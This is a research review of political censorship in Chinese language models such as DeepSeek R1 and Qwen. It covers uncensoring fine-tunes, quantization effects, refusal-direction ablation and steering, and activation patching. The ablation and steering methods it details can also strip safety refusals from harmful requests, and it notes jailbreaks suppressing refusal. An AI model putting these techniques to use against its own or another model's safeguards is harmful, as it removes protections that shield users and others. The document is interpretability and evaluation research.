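log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ log(π_θ(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

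Suppose the reference model begins an answer with "I am sorry" only 1 percent of the time, but nearly always completes the refusal when it does. Training can then produce refusals by making that opening much more likely. This adds at most log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, to the log ratio, and the rest of the refusal adds almost nothing because the reference model would have continued the same way. Training may produce the official account of Taiwan similarly, if the reference model was trained on enough official text to finish a familiar sentence.

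R1's censorship partly fits this description, since R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors. Rager and colleagues examined 300 answers, half of them refusals, from a 70-billion-weight version of R1. About 96 percent of the refusals had an empty reasoning section, but only 60 percent of the answers with an empty section were refusals. The rest included short replies to harmless questions and longer answers in line with official positions.

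Rager and colleagues then inserted an empty reasoning section before the model responded to 100 harmless questions. It refused three, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning is not enough to cause a refusal, so the question must also matter. They also found that the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the next word was 3.4 times as large after an empty section as after ordinary reasoning. They interpret this as a stronger tendency to refuse, which holds only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" to begin with.

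Other censored answers don't fit the idea. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. In one refusal that Naseh and colleagues print, the model produced hundreds of words of reasoning about the 1989 protests, including the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the declaration of martial law and the dispute over the number of dead, before it called the subject too sensitive and declined to summarize it.

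The tests by Casademunt and colleagues also suggest that censorship depends on more than the opening of an answer. Supplying the first few words of Qwen3-32B's answer revealed fewer facts than several of their other methods. If the censorship were entirely in those words, supplying them should have worked at least as well. However, their questions favoured false answers over refusals, and a false answer can begin the same way as a true one.

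### Can more training undo the censorship?

The worked example suggests that a second round of fine-tuning can undo the censorship, at least for the prompts it includes. Suppose a second developer uses the censored model as the new reference and, with the same β, gives factual answers a reward of 1 and official ones 0. The factor of 148 then multiplies the factual answers and exactly cancels the first change, so the model again answers factually 90 percent of the time.

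Two companies have tried to remove R1's censorship on a large scale, both by training it on example answers rather than with rewards. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its version, R1 1776, in 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, experts identified about 300 subjects that are censored in China. Perplexity then built a classifier to find prompts about them in several languages and collected 40,000. It paired each prompt with a factual answer and reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on these examples. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from.

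Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1, which it trained on about 350,000 examples on subjects that R1 blocks. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model for Microsoft, write that the team collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions into other languages, and used R1 and internal Microsoft models to write the answers. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page in its Azure catalogue lists only R1 as the source of the answers. If R1 wrote a good part of them, much of the training must have drawn on facts that R1 already had. Microsoft added 110,000 examples of safety refusals and similar behaviour from a public dataset.

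The figures in this table are the companies' own.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political training data | 40,000 prompts on about 300 subjects | About 350,000 examples |
| Test | More than 1,000 prompts, rated by people and AI judges | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages |
| R1 before training | About 85% censored | About 45% answered (implied by the claim of a 2.2-fold improvement) |
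| After training | 0% censored | 99.3% answered |
| General benchmarks | Within a few tenths of a percent on three tests; 79.8% against R1's 80.96% on a mathematics competition | Reasoning "fully" maintained |

The two tests are hard to compare. On Perplexity's test, DeepSeek-V3 censored roughly 73 percent of prompts, but Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 13.4 percent of theirs. Perplexity's judges looked for evasive and overly sanitized answers, a broader category than refusals and templates. On Microsoft's test, R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent of the prompts, almost the same as Microsoft's own model, MAI-DS-R1. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high for "satisfaction", but an internal language model based that score on relevance to the question, so a relevant answer with false facts could score well.

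Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card states that removing the censorship had no effect on core reasoning, but Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card reports a significant drop for R1 1776 on a Chinese-language mathematics test. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, but the drop is plausible if Perplexity's training disturbed how the model handles Chinese. Because of its added safety data, Microsoft's model refuses some requests that R1 answers, such as one for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. It is less politically censored than R1 but more restrictive on other topics, so it is a poor test of whether political censorship can be removed on its own.

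### Independent tests of R1 1776

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found no censored answers. This supports Perplexity's claim about refusals, but it is weaker evidence about state-aligned answers. They counted an answer as censored only if it was a template given without reasoning or a refusal given after reasoning. Perplexity trained R1 1776 to reason about these subjects before answering, so they might not have counted an answer that gave the official account after reasoning.

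After finding a way to get past R1's censorship, they also compared the accuracy of its answers with that of R1 1776's. On 600 of the prompts, OpenAI's o3 judged R1's answer more factual 62.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged R1's answers closer to reference answers from o3-mini-high in 70 percent of comparisons. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false, while R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s.

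The judges had to choose one answer each time, and AI judges may favour a particular style, so these percentages don't measure how often either model is wrong. Still, the error about Qin suggests that a model trained on thousands of answers about famous protests might attach the same protests to any dissident. Hassan and colleagues likewise describe R1 1776's answers as factual but templated. Perplexity's training seems to have replaced some of R1's standard answers with new ones, even though R1 already knew enough to give better answers.

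A second independent test found that the censorship could return when the model was compressed. Rager and colleagues studied a smaller R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from the 70-billion-weight version of R1. They searched for subjects that each model refuses and sorted them into groups. In its original 16-bit format, R1 1776 refused none of the groups about Chinese politics. After they compressed it to 8 bits, it refused ten, including ones on Taiwan, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship itself. They saw similar censorship on Perplexity's service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran a compressed version, although the company had tested the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, so the two results don't conflict if Naseh and colleagues queried the service after that date.

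The compression, called *quantization*, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If those values are 0.01 apart, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.532 to 0.534 rounds to 0.53 either way, so its change disappears. A weight that moved from 0.534 to 0.536 goes from 0.53 to 0.54 after rounding, five times as far as it should. Across many weights, rounding preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise, so a model whose behaviour depends on many small changes could revert to its old answers. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit what Yang, Sondej and colleagues found with DPO, which barely changed the weights.

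Distilled models may censor more than the tests by Naseh and colleagues suggested. The 70-billion-weight version of R1 was one of the distilled models that censored almost nothing in those tests, but in Rager and colleagues' experiments it refused every group of Chinese political subjects they examined. Rager and colleagues had the model write its own requests for help with each subject, whereas Naseh and colleagues used ready-made questions. The model's numerical precision may also have differed between the two studies.

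### Subjects outside the training set

Perplexity chose its training prompts with a classifier for 300 subjects, and tested the model on frequently censored subjects that probably overlapped with them. Zero censored answers in 1,000 prompts implies a true censorship rate below about 0.3 percent for similar prompts. The result doesn't measure censorship of subjects that experts left off the list, such as a provincial protest. It would also be the same whether training disabled the mechanism that leads to censored answers or taught the model a few hundred exceptions to it.

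Training a model on one subject may also change its behavior on others. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor Taiwan, it also began to censor other sensitive subjects. When Casademunt and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to be honest about unrelated matters, it stated more facts about Chinese politics. But in the Taiwan experiment the effect was weaker on subjects outside the training set, so a model trained to stop censoring some subjects might also change less on others.

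A direct test would leave 50 of the 300 subjects out of training and compare the model's answers on those 50 with its answers on the rest. Neither Perplexity's model card nor Microsoft's announcement describes such a test. Even this test would cover only subjects already known to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues' search avoids that limit by using each refused subject to look for others. But it counts only refusals, so it would miss a subject on which the model gives the official account instead of refusing.

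## Is censorship a single direction in the model's activations?

Casademunt and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusal from Qwen3-32B, and its answers then included more of the facts they usually omit. If one direction carried all of a model's political censorship, an engineer could remove the censorship by subtracting that direction from the residual stream, without retraining. Several groups have tried this on Chinese models, and their results differ, partly because they looked for different directions and subtracted different amounts.

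### How researchers find and remove a direction

The usual method needs two sets of prompts, such as questions on sensitive subjects and matched questions on other subjects. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one layer (often at the last token before the answer), and averages the vectors in each set. The direction is the difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1:

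v = (mean on sensitive prompts − mean on controls) / length of that difference

For any new activation h, the dot product h · v measures how much of the direction h contains. The researcher removes it with

h′ = h − a(h · v)v

where a is the strength of the ablation. Suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), so that h · v = 3. Then

a = 1 gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

a = 8 gives (3, 4) − 24 × (1, 0) = (−21, 4)

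The formula multiplies the component along v by 1 − a, so a strength of 1 deletes it, a strength of 2 reverses it, and a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Strengths above 1 therefore steer the model away from the sensitive prompts instead of just deleting what marks them. They can also produce activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive. In this example, a strength of 8 increases the vector's length from 5 to more than 21.

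Even a strength of 1 can overshoot, because zero isn't necessarily neutral. If sensitive prompts average 13 along v and controls average 9, setting a sensitive prompt's component to 0 moves it well past the controls. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, avoid this by measuring from the average activation on prompts where the model shows no clear tendency to refuse or comply.

The choice of prompts also affects v. As with Frank's probes, if only the sensitive prompts are about China, v will partly represent China, and removing it may make the model worse at understanding the question. Sorting prompts by whether the model refused them should give a direction closer to the censorship itself, though refused and answered prompts usually differ in subject too.

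### From one refusal direction to many

The idea that a single direction might control censorship comes from safety research. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a direction for refusal in each chat model it studied by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

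*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the later corrections to this result. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that *concept cones* of directions can produce refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions with no negative weights, so a cone built from v₁ and v₂ also contains v₁ + v₂ and 3v₁ + v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, removing v₁ leaves v₂ unchanged, so the model may still refuse.

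In the other correction, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. They found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and one for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass its safety training) had suppressed the refusal. By analogy, a direction found using politically sensitive prompts might track the model's recognition of the subject, its tendency to censor it, or both.

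Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0, which means they were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusals.

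Removing a direction had less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. A direction can therefore be enough to cause many kinds of refusal without being necessary for all of them. None of the 11 kinds of refusal they studied was political, so political refusal might depend on the safety direction, a direction of its own, or a combination of several.

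### A direction for skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans looked for political censorship in three models distilled from R1, all based on Qwen2.5. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects the Chinese government would probably object to. The models often left the reasoning section empty, as did the larger distilled model that Rager and colleagues tested. Cyberey and Evans call this *thought suppression*.

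| Distilled model | Refused | Skipped the reasoning | Skipped it without a stock refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion weights | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion weights | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion weights | 44% | 75% | 33% |

The models skipped the reasoning on no more than 3 percent of harmless prompts. Nearly all refusals of sensitive prompts came without reasoning. The answers in the last column often stayed close to the official position, so skipping the reasoning was associated with this form of censorship as well as with refusal.

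These rates are far higher than those Naseh and colleagues found in R1's distilled models. The prompts differ, and Cyberey and Evans took some of theirs from a collection of prompts chosen because an earlier Qwen model refused them. The format may also matter. DeepSeek recommends starting the model's output with the marker that opens the reasoning section and a line break, which makes the model reason. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break, so the model could skip the reasoning.

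The next token shows which way the model will go. A single line break starts the reasoning, and a double one leads straight to the end of the section. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by subtracting one probability from the other:

suppression score = P(double line break) − P(single line break)

They then found the direction that separates high-scoring prompts from low-scoring ones. Removing its component in the 7-billion-weight model made the two line breaks about equally likely, so removal alone would probably not have ended the suppression. To get the model to reason reliably, they had to reverse the component.

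The effect on political answers is less clear, because Cyberey and Evans give examples rather than rates. With the component reversed, the model listed reasons why the events in Tiananmen Square are taboo, including political suppression, information it evidently had. On Taiwan, the unsteered model upheld the One China principle. With moderate steering it described the issue as complex, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. That last answer is harder to interpret as a fact the model had been withholding, because Taiwan's status is disputed. The direction may partly encode a political position, and steering far enough against that position could simply produce the opposite one.

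### Removing political refusals from a larger Qwen model

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) measures censorship in Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model with 80 billion weights. The paper counts state-aligned answers, deflections and omissions as refusals, as well as outright refusals, and uses an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge the answers. By this count, Qwen3-Next censored its answers to 92 percent of 340 test prompts on Chinese politics.

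They compared the ordinary difference between averages with a version that allows for how much activations normally vary:

v is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (mean on refused prompts − mean on answered prompts)

Σ describes how the activations vary among answered prompts, and λI is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the two averages differ by (2, 2), but among answered prompts the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, dividing each difference by its variance gives about (0.5, 8). The new direction depends mostly on the second number because a difference of 2 is much more unusual there. The full method also gives more weight to clear refusals and clear answers.

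The researchers tried each method with two sets of prompts. The narrow set contained sensitive and ordinary questions about China. The broad set added further sensitive questions, along with mathematics, programming and general conversation. The table shows the effect of steering on political censorship, on refusals of 100 harmful requests, and on a test of engineering knowledge.

| Prompts and method | Political prompts censored | Harmful requests refused | Engineering questions correct |
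| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 92% | 99% | 77% |
| Narrow set, ordinary difference | 33% | 81% | 73% |
| Narrow set, weighted and variance-adjusted | 47% | 90% | 73% |
| Broad set, ordinary difference | 59% | 92% | 75% |
| Broad set, weighted and variance-adjusted | 24% | 99% | 68% |

The last method comes closest to passing the selectivity test, because it left safety refusals intact. However, it lowered the engineering score by nine percentage points, the largest loss on any of the six ability tests. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider the political refusals fully removed, since they expect a reasonable model to decline 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, some of which could count as incitement. But the ordinary difference on the narrow set also brought the refusal rate into that range, and its main disadvantage was the loss of safety refusals.

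In this work, the simplest method removed most of the censorship when the prompts suited it. The figures therefore don't really support Frank's claim that the work shows political refusal in Qwen resists standard ablation. The researchers' final settings also subtracted a fixed amount of the vector at every token, whatever the activation already contained, rather than using ablation. Their software could first delete the activation's existing component along the vector, as Cyberey and Evans did, but its automatic search for the best settings never selected that option.

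In two models with 4 billion weights, the same method reduced political censorship from 81–89 percent to about a third, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests to 78 percent in one and 55 percent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals similarly, while the larger model represents political refusals differently from the rest. If so, censorship would become easier to separate from other refusals as models grow, but the evidence includes only one large model.

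Adding the vector instead increased refusals. For questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, the refusal rate rose from 25 percent to nearly 50 percent with little change on general prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest change on those prompts. When the researchers increased the strength to reach 100 percent, the model refused most general prompts too. A direction found largely from questions about China therefore also affects refusals on other topics.

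García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed across many dimensions, because the ten largest numbers in their vector account for only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. But a single direction can spread over many dimensions, as the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does over four. The best setting used 16 layers, each with its own vector, which is a stronger reason to doubt that one direction is enough. The evaluation didn't measure accuracy, so some answers that no longer counted as refusals may have been wrong.

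### Does removing a political direction produce accurate answers?

Frank measured accuracy and reports that three of four models (GLM-4-9B, a distilled R1 with 7 billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini) answered factually once the political direction was removed. Frank took the direction from the same 48 prompts used to train the probes. A human reader classified 32 answers with no direction removed, 32 with the political direction removed, and 32 with a direction for safety refusals removed.

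| Answers to political questions | Before ablation | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 15 (46.9%) | 17 (53.1%) | 14 (43.8%) |
| Partly factual | 5 (15.6%) | 7 (21.9%) | 11 (34.4%) |
| Evasive | 6 (18.8%) | 4 (12.5%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| Invented or off the subject | 5 (15.6%) | 4 (12.5%) | 2 (6.2%) |
| Refused or garbled | 1 (3.1%) | 0 | 0 |

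With the political direction removed, the models gave two more accurate answers than before and two fewer evasive ones. Changes this small could easily be chance. Nearly half the answers were accurate before the ablation, so most of the accuracy afterwards isn't a result of it. Removing the safety direction did about as well, with 25 accurate or partly factual answers compared with 24 for the political direction. A second reader agreed closely with the first about which answers were accurate, but only moderately about which were partly factual.

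The choice of models limited what the experiment could show. Phi-4-mini doesn't come from a Chinese developer, and GLM-4-9B already answered most sensitive questions accurately, even in Chinese. The distilled R1 mostly gave official accounts in Chinese, but the 32 prompts appear to come from Frank's English set. Each of the three models refused only two to five prompts in a set of 48. Frank reports that removing the political direction ended these refusals, while removing directions for sentiment, formality or a random quality changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. But 8.3 points is four of the 48 prompts, more than the distilled R1 had originally refused.

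Qwen3-8B is a better test because it refused 17 of 72 prompts. On this model, the control directions changed the refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. A direction taken from prompts about Tiananmen alone reduced refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. A direction taken from eight subjects together reduced refusals on the larger set only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent.

Frank suggests that combining subjects dilutes the effect on each one. Suppose the eight subjects have separate directions, equally strong and at right angles to each other. Removing the average of these directions with a strength of 1 would reduce each subject's component by only an eighth. A strength of 8 would cancel it, but would also push the activation backwards along the other seven directions. Qwen3-8B may not work this way, but the example shows how refusals on many subjects could persist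 after one shared direction is removed, even if each subject has its own direction.

A follow-up experiment adds little because refusals were already at zero before the ablation. To avoid choosing the ablation strength on the same prompts used for testing, Frank chose it on two Tiananmen prompts and tested it on two others and on eight from the wider set. Refusals were at or near zero afterwards.

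### Why Qwen3-8B wrote about Pearl Harbor

Removing the political direction from Qwen3-8B ended its refusals but didn't make it accurate. Of 96 answers, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen or Waterloo instead of Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Another 20 percent gave a wrong date, 14 percent were generic text that lost the subject, and 19 percent were garbled. Only 1 percent were accurate. (Frank's summary puts wrong events and dates at 72 percent, but the detailed figures reach that level only if they include the generic text.)

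Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's knowledge of these events is entangled with the censorship, so that removing one removes the other. Another possible explanation is that the steering was too strong. A strength of 1 would delete the political component, but the experiment used strengths from 2 to 20, all of which reversed it, and a strength of 20 made it 19 times as large. The direction runs from the controls towards sensitive Chinese subjects, so steering hard the other way should take the model towards subjects outside Chinese politics, such as Pearl Harbor and Waterloo. If the model still confused the events at a strength of exactly 1, entanglement would be more likely.

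The direction also came from differences in subject, and the model needs to represent the subject to answer. Casademunt and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the larger Qwen3-32B and recovered many facts. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the damage may depend on both the direction removed and the model.

The detailed results show that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B did not remove its political censorship, although Frank says it did. Of the 48 answers, 35 percent were still refusals and another 23 percent were evasive. None was accurate, though 13 percent were partly factual, and none described the wrong event.

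### Are political and safety refusals separate?

If political and safety refusals used the same direction, removing one by this method would also affect the other. Frank compared the two directions in five models, using 120 pairs of prompts to find the safety direction. In four of them (Qwen3-8B, the distilled R1, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B), the directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities mostly between −0.03 and 0.06.

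In GLM-4-9B, by contrast, the similarity was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about zero in the late ones. When Frank used a wider range of political prompts, the early-layer similarity dropped to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The number of prompts also affected the results. Yi's similarity was 0.83 with only eight pairs for the safety direction, but 0.06 with the full set.

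A cosine similarity near zero is only weak evidence of separation, because most pairs of directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, typically with a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Different directions can also have their effects through the same components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that safety refusal vectors with similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 worked through largely the same connections. The side effects that García-Ferrero and colleagues measured are more direct evidence, and they show good separation in one large model and poor separation in two small ones.

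Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B. It had a similarity of 0.004 with GLM's own direction and barely changed refusals, which fell from five of 48 prompts to four. Frank concludes that each developer's training produces its own arrangement. But the two networks started from different random weights, so the hundredth number in a Qwen activation has no particular relation to the hundredth in a GLM activation. A direction for an unrelated concept, such as the colour blue, would probably fail to transfer too. A fair test would first have to translate between the two models' activations.

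### Comparing two models feature by feature

*Model diffing* compares the internal activations of two models to find out how they differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used it on Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A *crosscoder* is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds both models' activations from a small number of them at a time:

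activation in Qwen ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

activation in Llama ≈ f₁l₁ + f₂l₂ + f₃l₃ + …

Each f is the strength of a feature on a given piece of text, and the matching q and l are that feature's directions in Qwen and Llama. A standard crosscoder tends to learn features that both models share, because these help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model. A feature reserved for Qwen has l = 0, so it can't contribute to Llama's activations.

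The researchers trained the crosscoder on ordinary web text and conversations, without a set of sensitive prompts. One of the features reserved for Qwen is what they describe as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. Across 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers as more aligned with the party as the feature was strengthened and less aligned as it was reversed, and rated them as still coherent. Strengthening the feature also made Qwen write in line with the party when asked about other countries, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general.

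Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, a step missing from Frank's transfer test. When they used the map to translate Qwen's feature into Llama, it did not have the same effect. This means Llama has no matching direction, though it may still represent the concept. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. Translating Qwen's feature into another Chinese model, such as GLM, would show more directly whether different developers' censorship works in similar ways.

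The party feature appeared in every run of the crosscoder. Narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of Chinese "debt-trap" diplomacy appeared in only some runs. Another feature responded to text about Falun Gong, but steering it had no consistent effect. So Qwen3-8B seems to have one broad direction for official framing and several narrower ones that are harder to find reliably. Earlier work by Rager and colleagues had led the researchers to expect political features, and they chose candidates from automated descriptions before testing them, so the search was not entirely blind.

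Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made that model by post-training the base model of Qwen3-8B, so this finding is not fully independent evidence. The feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining or from DeepSeek's post-training, and they make no claim about which.

Their result also weakens the case that Qwen3-8B's knowledge and censorship are inseparable. This is the model that wrote about Pearl Harbor in Frank's experiment, and when they steered it, it gave coherent and apparently more truthful answers. However, the judge rated party alignment and coherence, so a vague answer or a fluent but invented one could also score well. Checking the steered answers against a list of facts like the one Casademunt and colleagues compiled would show whether steering recovered facts the model had learned about 1989 or just changed its writing style.

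## Which layers and components carry the censorship?

Steering changes what is in the residual stream, but it doesn't show which components put the censorship there or which ones act on it. An engineer would need to know both to remove censorship from the weights. Two studies from 2026 have looked for these components, one mainly in Qwen3-8B and the other in the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Both describe an influential stage around the middle of the network, followed by a later stage spread over many components. They differ on whether attention heads or MLP blocks contribute most. Neither study is known to have been peer-reviewed.

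### Swapping activations between two prompts

The main tool for this kind of search is *activation patching*, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher picks two similar prompts that lead to different behaviour, runs the model on the first and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second, replaces one component's output with the saved version, and checks how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer.

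Suppose a model refuses to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but answers the same question about the Berlin Wall. If copying one attention head's output from the Berlin Wall run into the Tiananmen run ends the refusal, the head is necessary for the refusal. If copying the head's output in the other direction makes the model refuse the Berlin Wall question, the head is sufficient.

Patching is more precise than deleting the head's output. A head may also carry the information that the text is in English or that it is a question, and deletion removes all of this. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. But those differences include the subject, so a head that only passes to later layers which place the question is about would show an effect even in a model that censors nothing.

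The two directions of copying can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose one head responds to "Tiananmen", another responds to "massacre", and the model refuses only if both are active. Replacing either head's output ends the refusal, so both heads are necessary. Copying only one head's output into a harmless run doesn't cause a refusal, so neither is sufficient. If either head can trigger the refusal alone, the necessity test misses both, as it would miss a filter and a trained refusal that cover the same subject. Copying either head's output into a harmless run would then produce a refusal.

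Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Researchers have found *backup heads*, which do little until another head is disabled, then take over part of its function. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. So if removing a component has little effect, the component may matter little, or others may have compensated for it.

A component's position in the network can also make the result harder to interpret. A component in layer 20 reads a residual stream that earlier layers have already written to, so its saved output reflects what those layers computed about the other prompt. Copying that output can restore a behaviour that was determined ten layers earlier.

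### Knockout and output attribution

In a *knockout*, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures what changes. This can show that a later component depends on an earlier one. But *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, warns that zeroing puts a network into states it doesn't normally enter. Some of the measured change may therefore be general damage.

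*Output attribution* needs no intervention at all. The residual stream after the last layer is a sum of everything the components wrote to it, so a researcher can split the model's preference for one word over another into a contribution from each component. Writing c₁, c₂ and so on for the components' outputs, and d for the direction that favours "Sorry" over the first word of a normal answer,

score of "Sorry" − score of answer word = c₁ · d + c₂ · d + c₃ · d + …

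The method treats the network's final rescaling as fixed. One run of the model gives a figure for every head and MLP block, so finding candidates takes little compute. But the figure includes only what a component writes directly to the output. If a head in layer 10 contributes 0.01 directly and causes a head in layer 30 to contribute 0.50, the method attributes only 0.01 to the first head.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric these methods use, or the way they alter the prompt, could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Interpreting a claim that a particular head triggers censorship therefore requires checking exactly what the researcher measured.

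### A candidate trigger in Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank combined these methods to look for the step between recognising a sensitive subject and refusing to discuss it. The political prompts came in 120 pairs, eight for each of 15 subjects. Each pair matched a question about China, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", with a similar question about somewhere else, such as "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?"

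Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers. Output attribution tended to rank heads near the end of the network higher. Head 17 in layer 17, which became the main candidate for carrying the censorship, ranked only 149th on an initial set of 24 pairs and 292nd on the full set.

Frank then intervened on each candidate head by changing its output along the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. The intervention used a strength of 5, which reverses the component along that direction and makes it four times as large. On the initial 24 pairs, head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, at 8.8 percent of the measured gap between sensitive and control prompts. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked sixth, at 1.8 percent.

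Frank then patched the ten highest-ranked heads from this stage. The measurement works as follows. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. The researcher then calculates how unlikely each token of that answer is after a given prompt, and averages the results:

ℓ(prompt) = average of −log P(token) over the control's answer

The answer is naturally less likely after the sensitive question than after its own, and the difference is the gap:

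G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head's output on the sensitive prompt is replaced with its output on the control. Sufficiency is the size of the increase when the replacement goes the other way:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive with the control's head output)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control with the sensitive head output) − ℓ(control)] / G

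Head 17 in layer 17 had the best combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads, averaging 1.13 percent and 0.34 percent over the 120 pairs. These effects are small. If ℓ were 2.50 after the sensitive prompt and 0.50 after the control, a gap of 2.00, patching the head would lower ℓ from 2.50 to about 2.48 and raise the typical probability of each token in the control's answer from 8.2 to 8.4 percent.

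The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the pairs' results 10,000 times, and the combined score was never as high, even taking the best of the ten heads each time. But this test can't show that the head is the best candidate in the network, because the patching did not cover the other 1,142 heads.

### Why call such a weak head a trigger?

Frank proposes that the network detects a sensitive subject by layers 15 and 16, that head 17 in layer 17 responds to this signal and triggers a response, and that heads in later layers amplify that response towards a refusal. On this account, head 17 has little direct effect on the output because it acts through the later heads.

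Two observations support the account. On sensitive prompts, the head attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on the controls it attends to punctuation. When Frank knocked out the head, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal words.

The knockout is the better evidence, though it is weaker than "five of six" makes it sound. The sixth head's contribution to refusal rose, offsetting almost a third of the combined drop in the other five. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out the suspected trigger weakened the later heads by 10.5 percent. Knocking out ten random heads at a similar depth, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9 percent on average and 7.7 percent at most. The suspected trigger had more influence than any of the random heads, but the later heads seem to depend on many components at that depth.

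More importantly, the patching measurement may not be about censorship, because it tracks how likely the model is to give the control question's answer to the sensitive question. If asked about Xi Jinping, even a model that discussed both him and Vladimir Putin freely would be unlikely to give an answer about Putin. Patching any head that helps carry the subject of the question to later layers would therefore shrink the gap, and heads that attend to the sensitive word are good candidates.

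This matters more because AI judges counted only nine refusals by Qwen3-8B among the 120 sensitive questions: all eight on Tiananmen and one on Falun Gong. In a separate run on 120 political prompts, an automated check also counted nine refusals, while two human readers counted 22 and 44. Even on the highest count, most pairs compare two answered questions. Some answers to the China questions were state-aligned, so part of their gap could reflect another kind of censorship, but the measurement doesn't separate that part from the change of subject.

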